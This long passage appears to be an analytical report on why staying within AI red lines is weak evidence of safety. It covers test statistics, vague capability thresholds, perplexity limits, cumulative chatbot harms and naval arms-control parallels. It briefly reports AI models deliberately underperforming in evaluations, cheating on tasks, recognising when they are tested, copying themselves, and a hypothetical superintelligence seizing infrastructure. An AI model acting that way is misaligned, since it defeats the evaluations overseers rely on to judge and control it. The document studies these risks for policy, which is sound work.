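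## Why staying under a line is weak evidence that an AI system is safe

A developer that has stayed within every red line may offer that record to customers and regulators as evidence that its system is safe. The record is some evidence, because a system that breaks a red line is plainly dangerous. The evidence is stronger the harder somebody looked for violations and the more of the possible danger the red lines cover.

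### From a clean test to a safe system

Suppose a red line forbids AI systems from copying themselves without authorisation, and a developer runs a thousand tests in which its model never tries to. The developer can truthfully report that it found no violation, but it can't yet claim that the model will never try. If the model's true rate of trying were 0.3%, there would still be about a 5% chance that a thousand tests would show no attempts. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would make about 3,000 attempts daily.

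The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, by the campaign's organisers, points out that a low error rate on ordinary prompts is not enough, because people search deliberately for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. To claim that the system cannot cross the line, the developer would also have to show that its testers gave the model tools as good as anyone will later give it.

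Even a proof that the model cannot copy itself would not show that it is safe. The developer would also have to rule out every other serious danger, including harms that build up from many acts that no red line forbids. The organisers describe red lines as an incomplete solution to the risks of AI.

### How much a pass lowers the risk

Suppose regulators test 2,000 AI systems, of which 200 are dangerous. The test flags 60% of the dangerous systems and 5% of the safe ones, so 80 dangerous systems and 1,710 safe ones pass. Passing the test lowers a system's chance of being dangerous from 10% to about 4.5% (80 in 1,790).

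In general, the chance of danger after a pass is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the share of systems that are dangerous, s is the share of dangerous systems that the test flags, and f is the share of safe systems that it flags.

Now suppose the test looks only for self-replication, and half of the dangerous systems are dangerous for another reason, such as hiding their mistakes. The test flags those 100 systems no more often than safe ones, so 95 of them pass, along with 40 of the 100 that copy themselves. A pass now lowers the chance that a system is dangerous only to about 7.3%.

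| Test | Dangerous systems that pass | Safe systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 1,800 | 10% |
| Catches 60% of all dangerous systems | 80 | 1,710 | 4.5% |
| Catches 60% of self-replicating systems only | 135 | 1,710 | 7.3% |
| Catches every self-replicating system, but no others | 95 | 1,710 | 5.3% |

A mediocre test for both dangers does better here than a perfect test for one. A regulator with a short list of red lines may be tempted to keep improving its tests for those, but after a while it would learn more by testing for other dangers.

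The 7.3% figure holds only if the two kinds of danger occur in different systems. If the models that hide their mistakes were always the ones that copy themselves, a test for copying would catch 60% of all dangerous systems, and the figure would be 4.5% again. Staying under a red line is therefore better evidence of safety if dangerous traits tend to occur together, or if developers who avoid one danger are also careful about others.

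A second test of the same quality would reduce the 4.5% to about 1.9% if its errors were independent of the first test's. It would add little if both tests missed the same systems.

A failed test is much more informative than a passed one. The test that catches 60% of dangerous systems flags 210 systems, of which 120 are dangerous, so a flag raises the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 57%. A regulator could reasonably stop a release because of one flag and still decline to treat a pass as proof of safety. Nobody knows these figures for real AI systems, but there are several reasons to expect tests to miss many dangerous ones.

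### Tests that understate what a model can do

Testers often fail to draw out a model's full ability. In a biology trial of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on novel laboratory procedures. Some used the model through its ordinary chat site, and the others had only the internet. A determined attacker could spend months on the same work, using software that lets the model do long tasks on its own. The trial also had only 20 participants, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

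A model might also underperform on purpose. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, looked for this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before release. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped its staff conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. Someone who saw only the scores would have had less reason to trust them. Recent models also recognise more often when they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a poorer guide to their behaviour in use.

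Even without any deception, the measurements can be too imprecise to show which side of a line a model is on. METR rates models by their time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In March 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The interval was so wide because METR had too few very long tasks and the model could already do most of the others. If a rule had banned models with a time horizon above 40 hours, the model could have been far below the limit or well above it.

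METR's original results showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. At the original pace, if a developer's best model is at half the permitted task length today, its successor could reach the limit in about four months.

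In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities were also getting harder to measure. A computer can mark a coding task by running the code, but it cannot mark a choice of research direction this way. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff had to score the designs themselves and considered none of them useful. A red line against AI that can run its own research would depend on such judgements, which are slow to make and easy to dispute.

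### "Not reached" and "could not be ruled out"

Companies already have to decide whether their models are below the capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, compared the thresholds for hacking and found them only weakly connected to evidence. Google's refers to "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks, and Microsoft's to "meaningful uplift" for a low- to medium-skilled attacker. Two honest assessors could test the same model, get the same scores and disagree about whether it had reached either threshold. The start-up Magic is more exact. One of its criteria is whether its model cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding unknown software flaws at least tenfold, but applying it requires knowing the current cost.

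The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling but does not define those methods, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* finds no consensus on what they are.

A company can conclude that a model is below a threshold even when its tests no longer settle the matter. Anthropic did this in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report it published on the model's abilities and risks. One of its thresholds was whether a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic said the model did so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling this out. It relied mainly on a survey instead, asking 16 members of its technical staff whether, with over 50% probability, three months of improvements to the surrounding software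 could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" and found that they either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as zero out of 16.

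Anthropic had a reason to question the five again, because several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. But by questioning only the people who gave the alarming answer, it could correct false alarms but not discover missed dangers. The wording of the question also hid some doubt, since an employee who put the chance at 40% should have answered no. Outsiders can make these criticisms only because Anthropic published the details.

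OpenAI handled a similar uncertainty differently in the same month. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, reported no definitive evidence that the model had reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking. OpenAI still applied the safeguards for that level because it could not rule out that the model had reached it.

"Not reached" and "could not be ruled out" can describe much the same evidence. They differ in whether doubt counts for or against the developer. A company that counts doubt against itself has to add safeguards under a capability threshold, but under a red line it would have to give up the release, so it would have a much stronger motive to write "not reached".

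### Goodhart's law and the perplexity limit

Regulators can reduce vagueness by using a measurable limit, as the US government did when it restricted AI chips by processing score and link speed. But they then face Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In the example with 2,000 systems, suppose developers learn what the test measures and train their models to pass it without making them any safer. If the test then catches only 20% of dangerous systems, down from 60%, a system that passes still has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous, which is hardly better than with no test.

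A measure can also drift away from the risk without anyone trying to cheat. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. They call this drift in precise lines the "specification problem" and list it among the main obstacles to red lines on AI that improves itself. One interviewee expected any fixed threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

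The researchers were split over whether red lines were a good idea. One called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair description of a crude public rule. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far AI has automated a company's research. Such a report would give regulators more information than a statement that a model is under the limit. Most of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, so the interviewees were not a random sample.

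A dispute between two AI companies in late 2026 shows the specification problem in a real proposal. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity, which is lower for better models, as a shared measure of progress. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the word that came next, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words.

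Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that perplexity could inform shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not pass each one until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. These limits are not red lines, because developers could pass them once that condition was met. But governments that wanted to ban AI above a certain level of ability would need some measure of this kind.

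Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well.

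凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, says that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily evade the limit by changing their training so that the loss looks worse while the model is no weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable but would score badly on ordinary text, because it would give almost no probability to words containing a Z.

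The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce behaviour that people did not intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, companies could stay under the limit and build more dangerous systems as a result. Carmakers in Japan did something similar when they made their cars heavier to qualify for an easier fuel-economy target.

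Two further findings suggest that AI systems can improve a lot with little change in perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all the progress in between. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with equal perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold, especially once a cap gave developers a reason to concentrate on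 other methods.

Perplexity can still be useful alongside other measures. Pachocki had acknowledged that it misses advances outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen and colleagues would make it one of a wider set of limits, and Kaplan would track it alongside a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, although a developer could still concentrate on whatever none of them measures.

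### Developers as judges of their own models

In most of these cases the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) found that this worried experts. In autumn 2024, the survey asked 166 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

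| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outside parties should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within thresholds | 1.44 |
| The limits of model evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply | 1.21 |
| Thresholds can be subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

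Private-sector participants were less worried about the limits of model evaluations, rating that statement 0.67 on average, compared with 1.46 among everyone else. They may know the tests better, or have more reason to defend them. The survey records opinions and doesn't measure how often companies understate risks, but the experts agreed more strongly about conflicts of interest than about almost anything else.

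Outside assessors help less if the developer controls what they may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that publishing it could help other AI developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and METR had the right to say that material had been redacted. Readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust, and METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations.

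### Proof in advance

Proponents of red lines have a reply to much of this. In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the campaign's organisers propose that developers should have to prove, before release, that their systems will stay within the lines, rather than leaving regulators to infer compliance from a lack of violations. The proof would be a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose. A developer that could not make the case would have to redesign the system. The organisers compare this with nuclear power, where an operator must show that a serious failure is extremely unlikely before starting a plant.

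A safety case would provide better evidence than clean test results alone. To argue that a model will not copy itself, a developer would have to explain why its tests would have revealed the ability if the model had it, what would stop the model if the tests were wrong, and how the safeguards would hold up against deliberate attack. A reviewer could then challenge each step. Doubt would also count against the developer, so a finding that a danger "could not be ruled out" would be a reason to withhold approval.

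The organisers admit that the developers of many current language models "probably" cannot provide such proof. Nobody can trace how these models work well enough to say confidently how often they will break a rule. The models also learn largely by imitating people, which does not make them safe. The nuclear comparison has a further weakness. Engineers can specify in advance most of the ways a reactor might fail, but Jackson and colleagues argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, which people use in open-ended settings.

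If regulators enforced the requirement anyway, it would amount to a ban on releasing such models until the science improved. The organisers accept this because they think the required level of safety should depend on what people need protection from, not on what developers can currently achieve. But a regulator under pressure to allow a popular product might approve a weak argument instead. Larsen and colleagues think a promise to write a viable safety case is easier to game than a perplexity limit, because it involves no concrete number. The reply therefore depends on independent reviewers who can see the evidence and refuse approval.

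A safety case also supports only the specific claim it defends. In the example with 2,000 systems, a flawless case against self-replication would keep all 100 self-replicating systems off the market but would not affect the systems that hide their mistakes. An approved system would still have about a 5.3% chance of being dangerous. To lower that chance further, regulators would have to ask for a case that the system as a whole is acceptably safe, which is a much broader claim than that it stays within a red line.

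## Harms that add up without any single act crossing a line

Some harm appears only when the effects of many AI systems, or of one system on many people, are added together, so a regulator could miss it even after demanding a safety case for every system. This kind of harm would build up even without red lines. But it can also grow while a company complies with every prohibition, and the company's compliance record will show no sign of it.

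### The railway at Ithaca

In the 1950s the passenger railway was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in any weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that the railway lost money and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed even the people who had stopped using it. Alfred Kahn, an economist at Cornell University in Ithaca, called this the "tyranny of small decisions" in a 1966 essay. Each traveller decided only how to make one trip, and no single ticket determined whether the line survived. The company decided to close it based on all the tickets together, and nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep it.

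Kahn suggested asking how much each resident would have pledged every year, through prepaid tickets, to keep the trains running. Kahn counted the closure as a market failure to the extent that these pledges exceeded what people actually spent on tickets.

*Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Odum, 1982) describes the same pattern in the loss of coastal marshes. Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of theirs between 1950 and 1970 because landowners converted hundreds of small tracts one at a time. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to preserve the marshes if asked. A ban on destroying a whole marsh would have stopped few of those conversions.

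Odum wanted higher authorities to decide such questions directly, but was pessimistic that they would. Agencies often left them to lower levels by default, and politicians found it easier to rule on one tract than to adopt a plan for the whole coast. A regulator who approves AI products one by one is in much the same position as an official who approves coastal tracts one by one.

### A rare harm and 1.2 billion users

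Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one in every 10 million users each week. A developer who followed 10,000 volunteers for a year would observe 520,000 weeks of individual use and have about a 95% chance of seeing no serious harm, so the chatbot would pass most tests of a single product.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. At the same rate, that would mean 120 cases a week, or about 6,200 a year. If the number of users doubled, the harm would double too, even though the model had not changed. If twelve companies with 100 million users each sold equally safe chatbots, each would cause 10 cases a week. The total would still be 120, but no company would look worse than its rivals.

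A large total does not show that the chatbot does more harm than good, since it may also prevent serious harm, such as by persuading people to see a doctor in time. It is also often hard to tell whether the chatbot caused a particular case. If the same 1.2 billion people would suffer 10,000 similar harms a week for other reasons, the chatbot adds 1.2% to that number.

Multiplying a rate by the number of users works when each case is separate, but less well when small effects build up in the same person or weaken an institution that everyone relies on.

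### Emotional dependence on chatbots

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Gizmodo calculated that this was about 1.2 million people and 5.4 million messages a week. Because the share of messages is a fifth of the share of users, a reviewer who checked messages at random would underestimate how many people were involved. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* also reports that 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania.

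The company published these estimates when it announced improvements to the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the changes reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. That figure measures single responses, not how many people came to depend on the chatbot less.

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and other researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sometimes over more than 100 exchanges, and apparently sent the answers word for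 word. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, saying things such as "it wasn't me", though no proposed red line comes close to covering a request for help with a text message.

Users rated these conversations more favourably than average. Developers often train models partly on such ratings, so they may be encouraging behaviour that users would reject if they could see its effect over several years.

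Moderate and severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. Sharma and colleagues could not say why, and the mix of users who send feedback may have changed. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm. They argue that repeated episodes compound, because people who act on distorted beliefs end up in situations that reflect those beliefs. However, they analysed each conversation separately for privacy reasons, so they could not follow anyone over time.

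There is less evidence that attachment to chatbots does lasting damage. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained AI companionship predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being, though people whose lives are already going badly may be more likely to keep using a companion. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that a review of 12 studies did not find that these bonds amount to true attachment or a distinct addiction.

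Heavy use may also be less common than headlines suggest. *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 2.7% of more than 24,000 students surveyed in England had used chatbots for this purpose, and nearly all of those students had also sought help elsewhere.

These findings make it unlikely that chatbots do serious emotional harm to most users, but they don't rule out serious harm to one user in a thousand. A trial of 183 people would probably miss harm that rare, which would still affect more than a million of OpenAI's users.

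### Accumulated damage and a final shock

Some researchers think accumulated harm could threaten civilisation. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the decisive route, one superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. It gains control of computers, factories and power supplies. Each gain makes the next easier, and nothing is strong enough to stop it.

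On the accumulative route to collapse, many AI systems cause limited damage in different places. The damage spreads between connected parts of society, such as the labour market and the political system, and problems in one part worsen those in another. Society gradually loses its ability to recover, until it collapses after a shock it could once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor.

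Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened society when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, and people who have learned to distrust everything they read cannot cooperate on repairs. Regional conflicts then grow into wars.

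Most of the evidence for this account supports its parts separately. Kasirzadeh cites the use of spyware against opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland, and research on how small failures spread through power grids and financial markets. None of this shows that AI harms combine in the way the scenario requires, or how close any society is to breaking down. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to model the process and test the models against historical data.

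One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the Covid-19 pandemic showed when it disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience.

A red line could still help when harms accumulate. The Global Call for AI Red Lines gives the example of a ban on the uncontrolled release of hacking agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The attack that starts the final collapse in Kasirzadeh's scenario is close to what this ban would cover, so enforcing it well might prevent the attack. But society would remain just as fragile, and a solar storm or a banking crisis could start the collapse instead.

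### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose control without a final shock. It starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, taxes and cooperation, so they cannot neglect people completely.

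As AI takes over more of this work, that dependence weakens. Workers whom a company can replace have less power to strike, and people who earn less have less influence as consumers. AI systems also get better at whatever institutions already reward, including things that are bad for people. Companies that grow rich this way can use their money to influence laws and public opinion, so people who lose economic influence lose political influence too. In the end people can no longer command resources or affect important decisions, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

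Each step may look harmless at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes armed forces giving up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. A ban on AI authority over nuclear launches would block one of those decisions and still allow the others.

As evidence, Kulveit and colleagues point out that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US national output for over a century. This shows how much the economy has depended on workers, but not that the dependence is about to end. They also cite rentier states, whose governments live on income such as oil revenue, depend less on taxpayers, and so can ignore their citizens more. The comparison probably understates the danger in one respect, because oil states still need human soldiers and officials. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which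 suggests that strong institutions can survive the change if they are in place first.

A government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on their taxes, so the problem would move from the economy to politics.

The main objection to both accounts is that they leave out resistance. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse. Real societies notice what is happening to them, organise and fight over it, which may slow or reverse a trend. *How to Count AIs* (2026) similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote and regulate, and could forbid AI in critical sectors.

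Kulveit and colleagues did consider organised opposition. They expect AI surveillance to help governments stop protests before they grow, and they expect countries that restrict AI to fall behind those that do not. Their disagreement with Jedlička is largely about timing, since people can resist effectively only while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička's criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it is not very reassuring, because the alternative it describes includes major social conflict. The red lines campaign is an example of the kind of opposition that Jedlička finds missing from these scenarios.

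### The case for drawing lines early

Proponents of red lines have considered cumulative harm. In its examples of possible red lines, the Global Call describes harms to children as "cumulative" and says they may not be immediately visible. It suggests requiring developers of AI for children to assess the effects on children's rights before release and to monitor their products continuously afterwards. These duties are not prohibitions, so the organisers evidently thought a ban alone would not be enough for this kind of harm.

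Some of the other examples include scale in the definition. One would prohibit using AI with superhuman powers of persuasion to manipulate large populations at the same time, and another covers mass surveillance. These prohibitions apply to a whole programme, so an operator could not defend the programme by pointing out that each message or camera was harmless. But they apply only when one operator is responsible for the programme, so a thousand companies that each persuade a few customers would not violate them.

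Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the campaign and head of the French Center for AI Safety, sees this problem as a reason to set red lines. Segerie does not expect either a sudden jump from current models to superintelligence or a large accident that warns everyone in time. Humanity could therefore pass a point of no return without noticing, so a useful red line has to come before that point.

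This is a good argument when regulators can observe the gradual change in a single system, such as in its ability to do AI research without human help. Each new model may be only slightly better than the last, and developers can always find a reason to release one more. Agreeing on a line in advance replaces these small decisions with one large one, much as Kahn and Odum wanted, and the line's exact position matters less than everyone's willingness to stop there.

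The argument is weaker for dependence on chatbots or the slow replacement of human officials, where the total harm can grow without any system becoming more capable. Segerie acknowledges that drawing lines early also has a drawback. OpenAI was afraid to release the full GPT-2 model in 2019, but Segerie now thinks a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. People who draw a line before the danger is visible have less evidence about where to put it.

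### Limits on a total

Governments do sometimes limit a total directly. In 1990 the United States passed a law to cap sulphur dioxide from power plants at 8.95 million tons a year, about half the 1980 level. Each plant needed an allowance for every ton it emitted, and monitors in the chimneys recorded the emissions. Radiation limits also apply to a person's total exposure. International guidelines recommend that workers average no more than 20 millisieverts a year over five years, so a task that is safe on its own becomes forbidden to someone who has reached the limit.

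Both limits rely on a unit that people can add up, a way to measure it, and somebody who has to act when the total reaches the limit. If nobody has to act, the total doesn't restrain anyone. In 2021 climate scientists estimated that the world could emit about 500 billion tons of carbon dioxide from 2020 onwards and still have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, but governments never divided that total into binding national shares.

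| Total | Unit | Measurement | Who must act at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide from US power plants | Tons | Monitors in chimneys | Each plant |
| Radiation at work | Millisieverts per worker | Personal badges | The employer |
| Serious harm from chatbots | Cases, often with disputed causes | Mainly companies' own data | Nobody yet |
| Loss of human influence | None agreed | Indirect signs, such as labour's share of income | Nobody yet |

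An annual limit is more promising for serious harm from chatbots than for the other AI case. Suppose a regulator allowed a service no more than 600 serious cases a year. With 1.2 billion weekly users, the service would have to reduce its rate from one case per 10 million user-weeks to about one per 100 million, and reduce it further as it gained users. To stop companies from escaping the limit by splitting up, the regulator would have to cap the whole industry and give each company a share. It would also need its own investigators, because companies that looked harder for harm would report more cases.

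An exposure limit for each chatbot user, such as a maximum number of hours, would be harder to justify than a limit on radiation. A millisievert does roughly the same damage whichever employer's machine it comes from, but an hour with a chatbot may help one person and harm another. Studies by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that both the model's behaviour and the user's can influence the outcome. People also use several chatbots, so enforcing a limit would require tracking them across companies, which would considerably reduce their privacy.

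Human influence over institutions is much harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues propose several indicators, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. But they do not know at what level human influence becomes critically weak, or how to distinguish AI that helps people decide from AI that replaces them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence. It does not specify how influence is distributed among people, so a society controlled by a few executives might score well. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control might go unnoticed until people had already given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition even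 within the narrower field of military AI.

Until researchers have better measures, a fixed ban on any such total would be largely arbitrary. A government could still choose an indicator and require its legislature to debate and vote once the figure passed a set level, so that it at least had to make the large decision openly. For chatbots, regulators would first need studies that follow users, including children, for years and compare them with similar people who use chatbots little or not at all.

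## What states built and did beneath arms control limits

Rival governments have agreed limits on weapons for more than a century, and they have usually kept building whatever the limits allowed. Most of these agreements set a numerical maximum, whereas an AI red line would ban the conduct entirely, so the comparison is inexact in places. But at least one arms control limit led some parties to build up towards it, an effect that the studies of factories and carmakers did not find.

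### Battleships and cruisers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning larger battleships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries largely stopped building them for ten years. The three biggest navies gave up 70 existing or planned capital ships.

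The negotiators could not agree on how many cruisers each navy needed, so they capped only the size of each ship and its guns, at 10,000 tons and 8 inches. Britain proposed those figures because they let it keep the largest cruisers it was then building. Most wartime British cruisers had been about half that size, with 6-inch guns.

Navies then began building cruisers up to the maximum. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, attributes the design of these heavy cruisers almost entirely to the treaty. According to Braisted (1991), in *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones*, by 1927 the British Empire was building 13 of them and Japan was building or planning eight. The United States had started only two, but by February 1929 it had built, begun or authorised 23.

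At least one of these governments, Britain, would have preferred smaller ships. In 1927 it wanted about 70 cruisers to protect its trade routes but could not afford that many at full size, so it proposed a class of 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns (Naval Gazing, *Interwar Naval Diplomacy*, 2019). The American navy rejected the idea because it wanted ships that could cross the Pacific. A 7,500-ton cruiser would have been at a disadvantage against a 10,000-ton one, so each navy had a reason to build to the maximum if its rivals did, whether or not anyone thought large cruisers had become more acceptable.

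Without the treaty, cruisers would probably have grown anyway, since the Americans wanted long range and Japan was already planning ships with guns of nearly 8 inches. But they would have varied more in size, and battleships would have taken more of the money, though how much more is disputed. The US Navy's senior advisers had proposed battle fleets of a million tons each for Britain and the United States. The naval history blog Naval Gazing doubts that either government would have paid for another naval race. Hall shows that British naval spending plans fell from £157 million to £84 million the year before the Washington talks began, which supports this view.

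The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the number of heavy cruisers to 18 for the United States, 15 for Britain and 12 for Japan, and capped the total tonnage of lighter ones. Hall argues that the treaty averted a cruiser race between Britain and the United States. For four years both countries kept their smaller warships at about the pre-treaty level, well below the new limits. They didn't expect war soon, wanted to save money, and thought the next conference might lower the limits again. Japan stayed at or near its limits throughout.

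The American position changed as unemployment rose and Japan became more threatening. In 1934 Congress authorised the navy to build up to its treaty limits. Naval Gazing suggests that the limits helped admirals, who could present them to their governments as an agreed target. Japan and the United States also used the light cruiser category to build ships as large as heavy cruisers, each with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. Japan later refitted its ships with 8-inch guns.

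The cruiser case is mainly a warning about negotiated maximums for AI, such as a cap on training compute. A country whose models were trained with much less compute than the cap allowed might treat the cap as the level it was entitled to reach.

### Launchers and warheads under SALT I

SALT I, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, consisted of a treaty limiting missile defences and a five-year interim agreement on offensive missiles. The interim agreement froze the number of launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes used to fire long-range missiles. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate limits for submarines. The agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile.

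American engineers had already learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. They first tested such a missile in 1968, and the air force began deploying it in 1970. Until then, the country's 1,710 launchers could hit 1,710 separate targets in one salvo. By the late 1970s, 550 land-based missiles carried three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles typically carried ten, so the same number of launchers could hit about 7,300 targets. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973, and by the mid-1980s it had more than 6,000 warheads on about 1,400 land-based missiles.

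The negotiators knew about the problem. In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged proposals to ban multiple warheads. The Americans insisted on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow refused. The Soviet proposal would have let testing continue, so Soviet engineers could have caught up with the Americans.

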